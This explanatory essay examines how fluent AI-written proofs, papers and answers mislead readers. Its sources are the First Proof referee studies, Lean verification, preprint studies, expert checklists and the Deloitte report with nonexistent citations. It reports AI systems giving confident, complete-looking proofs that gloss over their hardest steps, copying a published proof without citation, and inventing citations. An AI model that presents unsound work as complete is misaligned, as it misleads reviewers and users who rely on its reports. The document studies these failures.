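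The study's automated check found no errors by the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. These systems therefore habitually explain easy points in careful detail, whether or not the proof is sound, and the reader learns nothing from that detail about the next step.

The older model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did make errors. Li and colleagues ran it three times, and after expert review, 26 of its 1,395 proofs were counted as wrong. The errors were concentrated on difficult propositions, whose human proofs averaged 755 words, more than twice the overall average. This counts against the claim that model errors are random. The model got no proposition wrong in all three runs, but it got four wrong in two runs, compared with about 0.5 expected if errors were independent of the proposition. The hard propositions were riskier on every attempt, although a second attempt usually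 succeeded.

### Solutions that referees admired

ProofCouncil also attempted the problem about invariant distributions, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks and a team with different kinds of expertise to solve it. The difficulty was a term in the equation that is too irregular for the usual methods. ProofCouncil controlled this term with the same recent technique as the human team, but applied it differently and proved a stronger intermediate result. The referees considered the argument novel.

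They complained that the text didn't point out the importance of the first lemma, where most of the difficulty lay, before proving it. A reader without their expertise would have had trouble seeing which part of the solution to check most closely, although the lemma's proof was sound in this case.

Quality could vary just as much within a single solution. One problem, from Richard Schwartz, was to prove that √3 is the limiting length-to-width ratio for a variant of the paper Möbius band, a strip joined to itself with a half twist. The first half of ProofCouncil's proof adapted a published paper by Schwartz, in places line by line and with the same labels, without citing it. Both referees objected, and the editors said a human journal would probably have rejected the submission immediately. The second half built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees and impressed them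 once they had untangled the notation. The solution received an overall grade of "minor revisions".

Clarity was a poor guide to correctness. ChatGPT's matroid solution was easy to read but was rejected. The UCLA system's solution to a problem about lattices was correct and complete, but one referee found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

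### Why the pattern misleads a referee

Few referees can examine every line of a proof with equal care, so they look for signs of where to slow down. When the author is human, correct small steps suggest care, and the longest passage is often the hardest. A specialist who writes "by standard arguments" has usually made the argument before and finds it dull. A referee who expects the same of the AI solutions in the second batch would gain confidence from the routine pages and then read quickly past the gap.

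The organisers had already met this difficulty in the first batch. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A student who uses terms like "invariant measure" correctly for ten pages has normally learned the difference between "every state" and "almost every state". A referee can therefore treat correct vocabulary as evidence that a student understands the material, but it is much weaker evidence in a model's proof.

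Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who wasn't directly involved, compared the models with students: "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors." He added that the models "are not very honest". The errors alone can't establish a motive, because a system that had learned to write proofs that look complete could make the same mistakes without any aim to deceive. Either way, a referee who assumes that the author was trying to expose weak points will look in the wrong places.

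Scientific American also reports two typical faults from the first batch. Models cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, which ChatGPT did again in the second batch. They also made crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where readers easily miss them. A referee who has learned to check only the passages that lack detail would overlook these mistakes.

Random spot checks are as likely to miss a single bad step in a proof as a single severe error in a report. A referee who first asks which step the theorem depends on may need to read only one or two paragraphs closely, but identifying that step takes expertise. A less expert reader can still check whether the sources cited where the proof gives the least detail contain the claimed results. That would have exposed the "Quoted Theorem" and the two probability lemmas, but it would have exposed the error about invariant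 distributions only if the reader had noticed the word "almost".

### When a wrong proof scores less than no proof

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on 14 October. The organisers had changed the rules so that a wrong proof could score below zero, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. In the second batch, a wrong proof and a missing one had both counted as not passing, so there was no penalty for submitting a doubtful proof.

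Suppose, as a simplification, that a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and a blank earns 0. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. If wrong proofs scored 0 instead, the expected score would be p, and answering would be better than leaving a blank even with a 1% chance of success. The Dutch speakers who competed for a prize for the most correct answers had the same reason to guess.

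First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, which the referees scored separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, which now used Astra along with several other models, solved nine. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other three systems' results on a scale from −1 to 1, where at least 0.5 counted as correct. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four problems, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Anthropic's system, Siege, solved three and declined five, each of which scored zero.

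Siege was right on three of the five problems it answered, and Astra was right on seven of ten. Five answers are too few to show whether Siege chose well, and nobody knows how it would have done on the problems it left blank. But a blank can't mislead a mathematician, who can see that the problem still needs work. If all ten problems come back with confident proofs, the mathematician has to find the bad ones.

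The October scores aren't directly comparable with the June ones, because the problems were new, their solutions could be longer, and the grading had changed. First Proof states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, that increase counts the solution it failed to deliver in June as a success, since only six of its June solutions had passed. The organisers had thought it plausible that the missing solution would have been flawless.

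Citations had improved substantially, though the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. The quality of the writing is therefore a weak sign of whether a proof is correct. The announcement gives scores but doesn't describe the mistakes, so it's unclear whether the wrong proofs still glossed over their hardest steps.

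### How many errors an AI referee finds

Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested how much of this grading AI could take over. They turned the second batch into a test called FirstProofGradingBench. They left out one system whose proofs had too many errors, then kept only the solutions that the referees unanimously judged either to need major revisions or worse, or to be essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones.

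GPT-5.5 then combined the referees' reports into a list of 24 separate errors, each with the exact passage and a description of the fault. The referees had agreed on each proof's grade, but not necessarily on each error. One of the 24 is a sentence about matroids that ends "which is precisely the asserted reversal of containment of tropical linear spaces". The wording is exact, but the solution gives no calculation or argument to support it.

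The simplest checker was a single model that read the whole proof and listed its errors. It found 54% of the 24 errors, or about 13, and 76% of the faults it reported were real. Barkallah and colleagues compared this with a method in which a model first rewrites the proof as a set of small modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. This method found 66% of the errors, or about 16, and 77% of the faults it reported were real.

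One solution to a competition problem proved that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. Pages later, it treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements sound alike and are far apart in a long text. In the module, the premise is directly above the conclusion, so the checker can see that the premise doesn't imply the conclusion.

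Dividing a proof into modules may also help readers notice when an important step has too little detail. If a solution has three pages on a routine estimate and one sentence on the crucial step, readers tend to focus more on the estimate. In the rewritten proof, the crucial step has its own module, which states a strong conclusion with almost no support. This could explain some of the improvement, though Barkallah and colleagues didn't test it.

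Running the checkers repeatedly helped little. Combining several runs raised the method with modules from 66% to 71% but hardly improved the simple checker, which mostly missed the same errors each time. One possible reason is that the proofs and the checks came largely from versions of the same model, GPT-5.5, which may tend to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes.

A checker can be useful without finding every error, since one real error is enough to send a proof back. If it finds each error independently with a probability of 66%, it will find at least one error in 66% of proofs that contain one and 88% of proofs that contain two (1 − 0.34²). It is harder to estimate how often the checker would object to a correct proof, because three correct proofs are too small a sample.

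The same approach worked much better on competition problems, where eight runs with a smaller model found around 90% of the errors. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, that model missed about 40% of the known errors. Mathematicians publish faulty lemmas too. In one of these papers, the authors wrote that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that they no longer knew whether their main result was true. The collection records only which lemma failed, so we can't tell from it whether human authors also give too little space to the step that goes wrong.

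Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that their own system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second batch under their criterion, including Guth's. Only an AI model judged the proofs, and they caution that its verdicts are not the same as expert validation. A checker that misses about a third of the errors in such proofs could easily have passed some proofs that human referees would reject.

### What a proof checked in Lean guarantees

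Another kind of checker uses the rules of logic instead of a language model's judgment. A person or an AI system can write both a theorem and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from those rules. An author can't skip a step by writing "by standard arguments", because each step needs either an argument or a reference to a theorem already proved in Lean. The reference must match that theorem exactly, so the kernel would reject a proof that used a result about almost every state where it needed one about every state.

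Formalising a proof can expose a gap that its author overlooked. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a reviewer advised the paper's author to formalise an argument in Lean, with the help of AI coding agents, before submitting it anywhere. The author spent months doing so and found a gap in the proof.

According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, the kernel's approval establishes that one formal statement follows from the declared axioms and the results it builds on. A reader therefore still has to check the axioms and the statement.

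An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathematics needs a few, but an author can declare more. A system that couldn't prove its hardest lemma could declare it as an axiom, and the kernel would accept the rest of the proof. This would be the formal equivalent of ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem", but much easier to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. A reader can find where the proof is missing by looking for unfamiliar axioms on that list.

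A misstated theorem is harder to catch. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone translated it into Lean and forgot the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample. The kernel would accept a one-line disproof because the statement as written is false. Mistakes can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If its conditions contradict each other, no case meets them all, so the theorem is true but uninformative.

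Jiang, Zhang and colleagues have built a platform that checks translations into formal statements for added conditions, omitted cases and weakened conclusions. They warn that a proof can pass the formal check even when the translation is unfaithful. The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, because that requires a judgment about mathematics in ordinary language.

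This judgment became much more important in the second half of 2026, when AI systems began to prove major open problems and supply Lean versions of the proofs. In August, after OpenAI released ten such proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. On 6 October the company released 372 more results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, rate at least three of them at the level of a Fields Medal. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

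In November, people quickly did both checks on one proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that within a day of the proof's release, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library then certified the proof and the statement as correct, without any journal refereeing.

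When a proof has a Lean version, readers no longer need to search its steps for a weak one, however long the proof is. They still need to check the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which are usually far shorter than the proof. This takes an expert, but the expert knows in advance where to look.

Many proofs don't yet have a complete formal version. Barkallah and colleagues wrote earlier in 2026 that translating research mathematics into a formal language could take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. The October release shows how fast that is changing, but about 216 of its 372 results had no complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. For results without a complete Lean proof, a reader still has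 to find the hardest step and check whether the argument for it is there.

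## Scientific papers: when good writing stops indicating good work

The First Proof referees found that how clearly a proof was written didn't reliably show whether it was correct. They could check each proof by reading it closely, but journal editors receive too many manuscripts to do that, and they often take good writing as a sign of good research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether good writing is still such a sign. They collected about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

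### Finding the AI-assisted papers

Kusumegi and colleagues couldn't observe who had used a language model, so they estimated it from the words in each abstract. For each archive, they took 2,000 abstracts from each month between January and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They used the two sets to measure how often each word appears in people's sentences and in the model's.

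A program then gave every later abstract a score, α, an estimate of the share of its text that came from a model. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of the model's. If it appears in 6% of the sentences in a large collection, the best estimate of α is 0.5, because half of 1% plus half of 11% is 6%. The program uses all the words together to find the α that makes the observed sentences most likely. Kusumegi and colleagues counted a preprint as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1, since scores above roughly that level became more common after 2022.

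This method misses authors who used a model only for the main text or who heavily edited its sentences, and it can flag people who happen to favour the model's words. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only at 0.15 to 0.30 with those of a third detector that looks at a range of language features. Mathijs de Vaan, who led the study, estimates that AI-generated writing had reached around 30% of arXiv papers by 2024, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*.

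### Complex writing and publication

To measure the complexity of each abstract, Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign of a common readability score, the Flesch Reading Ease:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

Ten more words per sentence add about 10 points to the score, and so does one extra syllable in every eight words. For each preprint posted since the start of 2023, the researchers then checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

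More complex papers were more likely to reach publication if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The table, based on the regression results in the supplement, starts from a paper with a 50% chance of publication and shows the chance for an otherwise similar paper that is 25 points more complex. The adjusted columns account for the month of posting and the field.

| Archive | No sign of AI | AI-assisted | No sign of AI, adjusted | AI-assisted, adjusted |
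|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| bioRxiv | 51% | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| SSRN | 55% | 47% | 54% | 48% |

The supplement rounds its coefficients, so these percentages could be off by up to a percentage point, but they still show that complexity was a weak cue before language models were in use. An editor who always preferred the more complex of two human-written papers would have gained very little.

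The adjustment also shrinks the reversal, especially on arXiv, where the fall goes from six points to about one. Newer papers have had less time to reach a journal, and fields differ in both style and publishing speed, so part of the raw pattern probably came from comparing different kinds of papers. The adjusted figures support the claim that complex prose no longer counts in a paper's favour if a model helped to write it. This is more modest than the claim by Kusumegi and colleagues that the relationship "inverts".

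The same pattern appeared in about 28,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. A 25-point increase in writing complexity was associated with an average rating about 0.13 points higher for papers with no sign of AI and 0.08 points lower for AI-assisted papers, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of this difference came from long words, and sentence length showed a much weaker effect. Promotional language was also associated with publication only in arXiv abstracts that weren't AI-assisted, where it made up 0.97% of the words, compared with 1.64% in AI-assisted abstracts.

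Long words are an odd definition of good writing, and other editors have taken the same measure as a sign of worse writing. *More Versus Better* (2026), an editorial in *Organization Science*, reports that submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release while writing quality had declined. One sign of that decline was a sharp fall in Flesch Reading Ease, according to The Brighter Side News' *AI is flooding peer review*. By this standard, the greater complexity that Kusumegi and colleagues describe is worse prose. Their study therefore shows that sophisticated-sounding language has lost its value as a cue, but it doesn't directly test fluency, since text with longer words is usually harder to read.

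### Publication as a measure of quality

Publication is a rough proxy for research quality. A paper posted in May 2024 had only weeks to find a publisher. Some published papers also look unpublished because their titles changed. Kusumegi and colleagues checked 50 apparently unpublished SSRN papers by hand and found that five had been published. Journals also reject sound work that seems dull, and the rate of quotation errors in medical papers shows that they accept flawed work.

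Reviewers might also recognise a model's style and mark it down. At *Organization Science*, manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*. Either the other manuscripts reported weaker research or reviewers disliked their prose. To separate these explanations, researchers could give reviewers two versions of the same study, one in the author's own prose and one rewritten by a model.

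Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, argues that the mix of authors who use AI could produce the reversal by itself. Suppose that 500 authors with sound results have a model polish a few sentences, and 60% of their papers are published. Another 500 with thin results have it write the whole abstract, which makes the prose more complex, and 40% of their papers are published. Papers with complex abstracts would then be published less often, although rewriting an abstract wouldn't change a paper's chances. Fourie thinks that making fluent prose easier to produce should, by itself, only weaken the link between prose and quality towards zero. For the link to become negative, authors with weaker evidence would have to use the tools more. An editor could use such a pattern without knowing its cause, but it would disappear once careful authors relied on models just as heavily.

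Researchers also dispute how much more people write when they use a model. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that authors posted 36% to 60% more preprints after adopting one, depending on the archive. They dated adoption from an author's first flagged paper. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that this method tends to place adoption in busy months. If each paper has a 15% chance of being flagged, a month with four papers has a 48% chance of containing a flagged one, compared with 15% for a month with one paper. The months before the first flag will therefore tend to have fewer papers, and output will seem to rise even if the flags are random.

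Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that random flags produce a smaller rise than real ones. In a comparison that avoids the problem, authors flagged in 2023 posted about 17% more papers per month in early 2024 than in early 2022, though general growth in submissions could explain some of that increase. The dispute does not affect the results on complexity, but it matters to readers because more papers leave less time to check each one.

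### How clear prose lost its information

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) gives a general account of why such cues fail. A "mental proof" is a visible action that certifies something others can't see, such as what a person knows. It can work when the action is much harder for someone who lacks that knowledge.

Clear prose used to meet this condition fairly well. A biologist who understands a statistical test can explain in two sentences why it suits the data. A colleague who copied the test from another paper without understanding it has to avoid that explanation, and the result is often vague or awkward. A reader who knows no statistics can still notice the awkward passage and ask about it, as a listener might with a pause in speech.

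Imagine a paper with 80 sound passages and 20 weak ones. The author writes 90% of the sound passages clearly but only 40% of the weak ones, which leaves 20 unclear passages, 12 of them weak. A reader who checks those 20 finds more than half of the paper's problems. If the author then has a model rewrite everything, all 100 passages read well, because the model can make a weak passage clear as easily as a sound one. The reader can no longer use unclear writing to find weak passages, and checking 20 passages at random will find only four weak ones on average.

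Rewriting can also remove signs of doubt. Fourie cites a comparison by Jiang and Hyland (2025), in which ChatGPT's essays were organised at least as clearly as those of British university students but had far fewer expressions of how strongly the writer held a claim. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientists, considers the central failure of AI writing to be "unsupported persuasion", meaning fluent, well-structured text that looks properly cited but has too little evidence behind it.

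The clearest evidence for this mechanism comes from job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects, gave some users a tool that writes a cover letter for any job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications from before and after the tool's release. They measured how closely each letter matched the wording of the job advertisement. Before the release, applicants whose letters matched closely got more callbacks. Afterwards, the correlation between matching and callbacks fell by 52%.

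The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell within the first month, even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see which letters came from it. Experienced employers changed their behaviour the most. As the letters became less informative, employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

It is less clear how much harm this does. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same website to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate, wages or the share of jobs completed in the months after the tool's launch. Real letters were still somewhat useful, and employers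 had other information.

All these studies compare whole papers or letters, but the same reasoning should apply to passages within one document. Readers there have even less to replace writing quality as a cue, because an author's reputation doesn't help them tell which passages are more reliable.

### Why smooth explanations convince people

Readers who keep trusting good prose after it has become easy to produce will accept weak passages they would once have questioned. They are misled, while employers who stop trusting cover letters only lose information. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency," and it can make a statement seem more familiar and therefore more likely to be true.

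Fourie describes a related experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026), who collected more than 6,900 spoken explanations of financial choices. Listeners were more likely to imitate people who gave richer explanations, even when the wording varied and the arguments stayed roughly the same. This habit helped them on average, because people with correct answers tended to explain their reasoning more fully. The experiment tested rich speech rather than readable text, and its tasks were narrow. Still, it suggests how a sensible habit can become harmful without any change in the reader if, as Fourie points out, the connection between wording and evidence changes.

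An early study of ChatGPT shows people making this kind of mistake with text. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked the answers sentence by sentence and found errors in 52% of them, ranging from a few wrong lines to most of the text. The model was GPT-3.5, so the error rate is now only of historical interest.

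The wrong answers were well formed. Only 2% of the errors in code were in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, while 48% were in logic. In a larger sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT used fillers such as "I mean" 83% less often than the human authors, and tentative words such as "perhaps" 10% less often.

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to judge pairs of identically formatted answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run the code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. When asked why, seven mentioned logical, insightful explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing the errors.

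The programmers in this study preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. This is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly, so about 63% would have been wrong if the programmers had chosen at random. They also rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21). Fluency didn't keep them from noticing the difference in quality, but it helped many errors go unnoticed, even though they could test the code.

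A user could learn something about an answer's reliability from how obscure the question was, without relying on the answer itself. ChatGPT was wrong on 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed. It was also wrong on 47% of questions from before its release and 58% of later ones. Gans's model would predict both differences if popular, older subjects have fewer gaps.

### Whether readers can still tell

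Many readers believe they can recognise empty AI prose. *When Fluency Is Free*, a forum post, describes people skimming or skipping any text that is clearly AI-generated. Everyday experience is a poor test of this ability because readers don't find out about the AI text they miss. If 50 of 100 essays come from a model and a reader notices only the 20 worst, the reader will conclude that AI essays are easy to spot and always bad. A fair test has to hide the source, record the reader's guess and then check it.

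In such a test by Kabir and colleagues, the programmers correctly picked out ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They relied on its formal tone, length, structure, and strange errors. The task was easier than ordinary reading because they always had a human answer to compare and the model was an old one. Yet the same group missed 39% of the wrong answers, which suggests that recognizing a model's writing is a different skill from finding its errors.

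Lightly edited text is harder for software to identify. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four detection programs on 100 scientific abstracts before and after models had polished them. One program flagged 17 abstracts both before and after ChatGPT's polishing, another flagged 14 both times, and the other two flagged only slightly more afterward.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested whether readers can still judge the knowledge behind a text. More than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote applications or business pitches. According to Columbia Business School, each wrote four texts, two within their own expertise and two outside it, and used ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, then assessed the writers' expertise. They were 4% to 9% less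 accurate when writers had access to ChatGPT.

How much a 9% fall matters depends on how accurate the evaluators were before. If they had been right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, they would now be right about 55% of the time and would have lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. If they had been right 90% of the time, they would have kept most of that advantage.

Specialists who read closely can judge the work better, as the First Proof referees did when they rejected ChatGPT's readable solution to the matroid problem. They relied on their knowledge of the subject, which a reader can't replace by learning to recognize AI prose.

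### Authors who write in a second language

Clumsy prose has often made sound work look weak. A researcher with sound results and limited English writes awkwardly about strong and weak evidence alike. Fourie cites a survey by Amano and colleagues (2023) of researchers who had published one paper in English. Those from countries with low or moderate English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report a rejection blamed on their English.

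In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries. Among these writers, ChatGPT helped experts significantly more than non-experts. Presumably, poor English had hidden what the experts knew, and correcting it made the difference in knowledge easier to see.

The growth in output fits this account. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated the largest increases, about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. The objections to their dating method also apply here, and Fourie adds that some detectors wrongly flag the unassisted English of non-native writers. Nor does an increase in papers show that the research is sound. But Cowgill and colleagues' experiment measured accuracy directly, so it gives good reason to think that discouraging AI help with language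 would make some authors' work harder to judge.

Readers can't tell from good prose what the author asked a model to do, and the difference matters. If an author understands a passage and has a model correct the English, the result reflects the author's understanding. But the text can read just as well when the model has supplied an explanation that the author didn't have.

### Reviewing the work without the prose

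*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes removing almost all prose from peer review. Authors would submit a 1,500-word summary and an appendix of any length with their data, code and procedures. Human reviewers would read the summary and decide whether the research was worth doing. Models would rerun the code, recompute the statistics and give the reviewers a checklist of the results.

This would replace an easy signal of quality with tests that don't depend on style. A model that recomputes an average will get the same number whether the surrounding paragraph is elegant or clumsy. But the summary would still be persuasive prose, and authors could have a model write it. Kostakos replies that a submission would fail if its claims couldn't be traced to a sound appendix. That safeguard depends on how reliably models can check the appendix, and even the better of the AI checkers tested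 on First Proof solutions missed about a third of the errors. Recomputing also can't show that the researchers asked the right people or measured the right thing.

Without a better test, reviewers may fall back on reputation. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors could rely more on authors' status and institutions, which would cancel some of the benefit to newcomers. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave more weight to reputation scores. In medicine, a journal's prestige has been only a weak guide to the accuracy of its quotations, and readers can't tell from a famous name which of a paper's paragraphs is wrong. To find out, they have to open the cited source or repeat the calculation, which takes just as long when the paragraph is well written.

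## Experts looking for errors: scholarly answers and a government report

Few readers have time to open every cited source, so even specialists choose which parts of an answer to check. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied those choices by having ten scientists read AI answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. Although the scientists were well placed to find mistakes, only one reported a false citation detail, such as a wrong author or journal, before the researchers gave them a list of possible errors.

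### Ten scientists and a checklist

The AI system searched the papers for up to 60 relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, which was told to answer only from those sentences and to cite them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose a model that could run on local computers because some research institutions can't send documents to outside services. A current model would probably make fewer errors, so the study is better evidence of what experts notice than of how often AI is wrong.

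In the first phase, two experts on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on each answer. The team sorted the faults into types, which it turned into a checklist of 34 questions.

For the second phase, the team recruited ten other scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center. They had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, each expert first read the answers and described any problems without guidance, then evaluated the answers again with the checklist. The table shows how many experts reported some of the errors in each part of the session.

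| Error in the answer | Experts who reported it unaided | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets the main idea right but details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invents or wrongly defines a term | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a number | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a page, section, table or figure number | 1 | 2 |
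| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only new finds, since it has a zero for misinterpretations, which all ten experts had already reported.

Without help, the experts were good at finding errors about their own subject. One had asked how a safety system performs in "nominal operation", although the system only acts in a crash. The expert noticed that the model's answer didn't take into account that a crash can't be nominal operation. Another had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the model listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle that gives the device its name.

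All ten experts compared the answers with their papers. They closely checked numbers, tables and equations but mostly did not check the references. One expert noticed a false citation by chance because it garbled the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight experts reported false citation details, according to the study's table, though only five are named in its text.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know models often invent citations, and that checking bibliographic details was a burden in a short session. The experts may also have been in the habit of trusting a citation when the experiment is described correctly. That habit usually works with human authors, who rarely describe an experiment correctly but make up the journal it appeared in.

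No comparison group read the answers twice without the checklist, so a second reading may explain some of the newly found errors. But a second reading should also have turned up more invented numbers and wrongly defined terms, and it turned up none. Either the checklist drew the experts' attention to the references, or the answers had few errors of those other kinds left to find. The study also recorded only how many experts found errors, so it can't show what share of the false citations they found, even with the checklist.

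The experts found the checklist tiring. Answering all 34 questions for each of 12 answers would require 408 judgements, leaving about 18 seconds for each even if the experts spent the whole two hours on the checklist. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could look up citations in digital libraries and compare symbols with the source, leaving experts to judge whether an answer has missed the point. A short checklist of the errors that experts tend to overlook might provide most of the benefit, but the study didn't test one.

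### How one wrong acronym spoiled an answer

In the first phase, an expert asked about "BVI noise". In aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction. Each helicopter rotor blade leaves a swirl of air behind its tip, and the next blade makes a slapping noise when it passes through or close to that swirl.

The system expanded BVI (blade-vortex interaction) as "Boundary Value Problem", a type of mathematical problem. It then discussed monopole terms, which describe a source that pushes air out in all directions and draws it back, like a balloon that swells and shrinks. It should have discussed dipole terms, which describe the back-and-forth push of a changing force, because BVI noise comes mainly from the sudden change of force on the blade.

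Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe such explanations as internally consistent but incorrect. A reader who only checked the sentences against one another could therefore miss the mistake. Checking a later sentence against an acoustics textbook might not help either, because a sentence about monopoles can be true but irrelevant to BVI noise.

The expert knew what the letters meant and could reject the explanation at its first step. Readers who know nothing about helicopters could also notice the error, because the initials of "Boundary Value Problem" are BVP, which doesn't match the letters being explained. But a reader would compare the letters only if they were already suspicious.

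Readers could not depend on this system's admissions of ignorance. The experts in the second phase valued them, and one called the model's answer that it couldn't read the figures "a very virtuous response". But in the first phase, the model had answered that a paper didn't explicitly state the type of microphone architecture it described, even though the paper's entire purpose was to explain that architecture. A reader who trusted this answer would have stopped looking for information that was in the paper.

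### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

A 2025 incident in Australia shows what happens when nobody checks a report's references before publication. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. According to The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025), Deloitte found defects in the computer system and couldn't trace all of the framework's rules to the legislation behind them.

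The 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, also cited works that don't exist. One was a book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. According to its subtitle, it was a study of Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service. Papers released by DEWR (2025) show that six footnotes cited the book, each with a different page range, which would usually suggest that the writer had consulted it.

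Deloitte had also cited the nonexistent book in an earlier document, its *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*. That document listed a review of academic literature among the firm's methods and gave the book as an example in a footnote.

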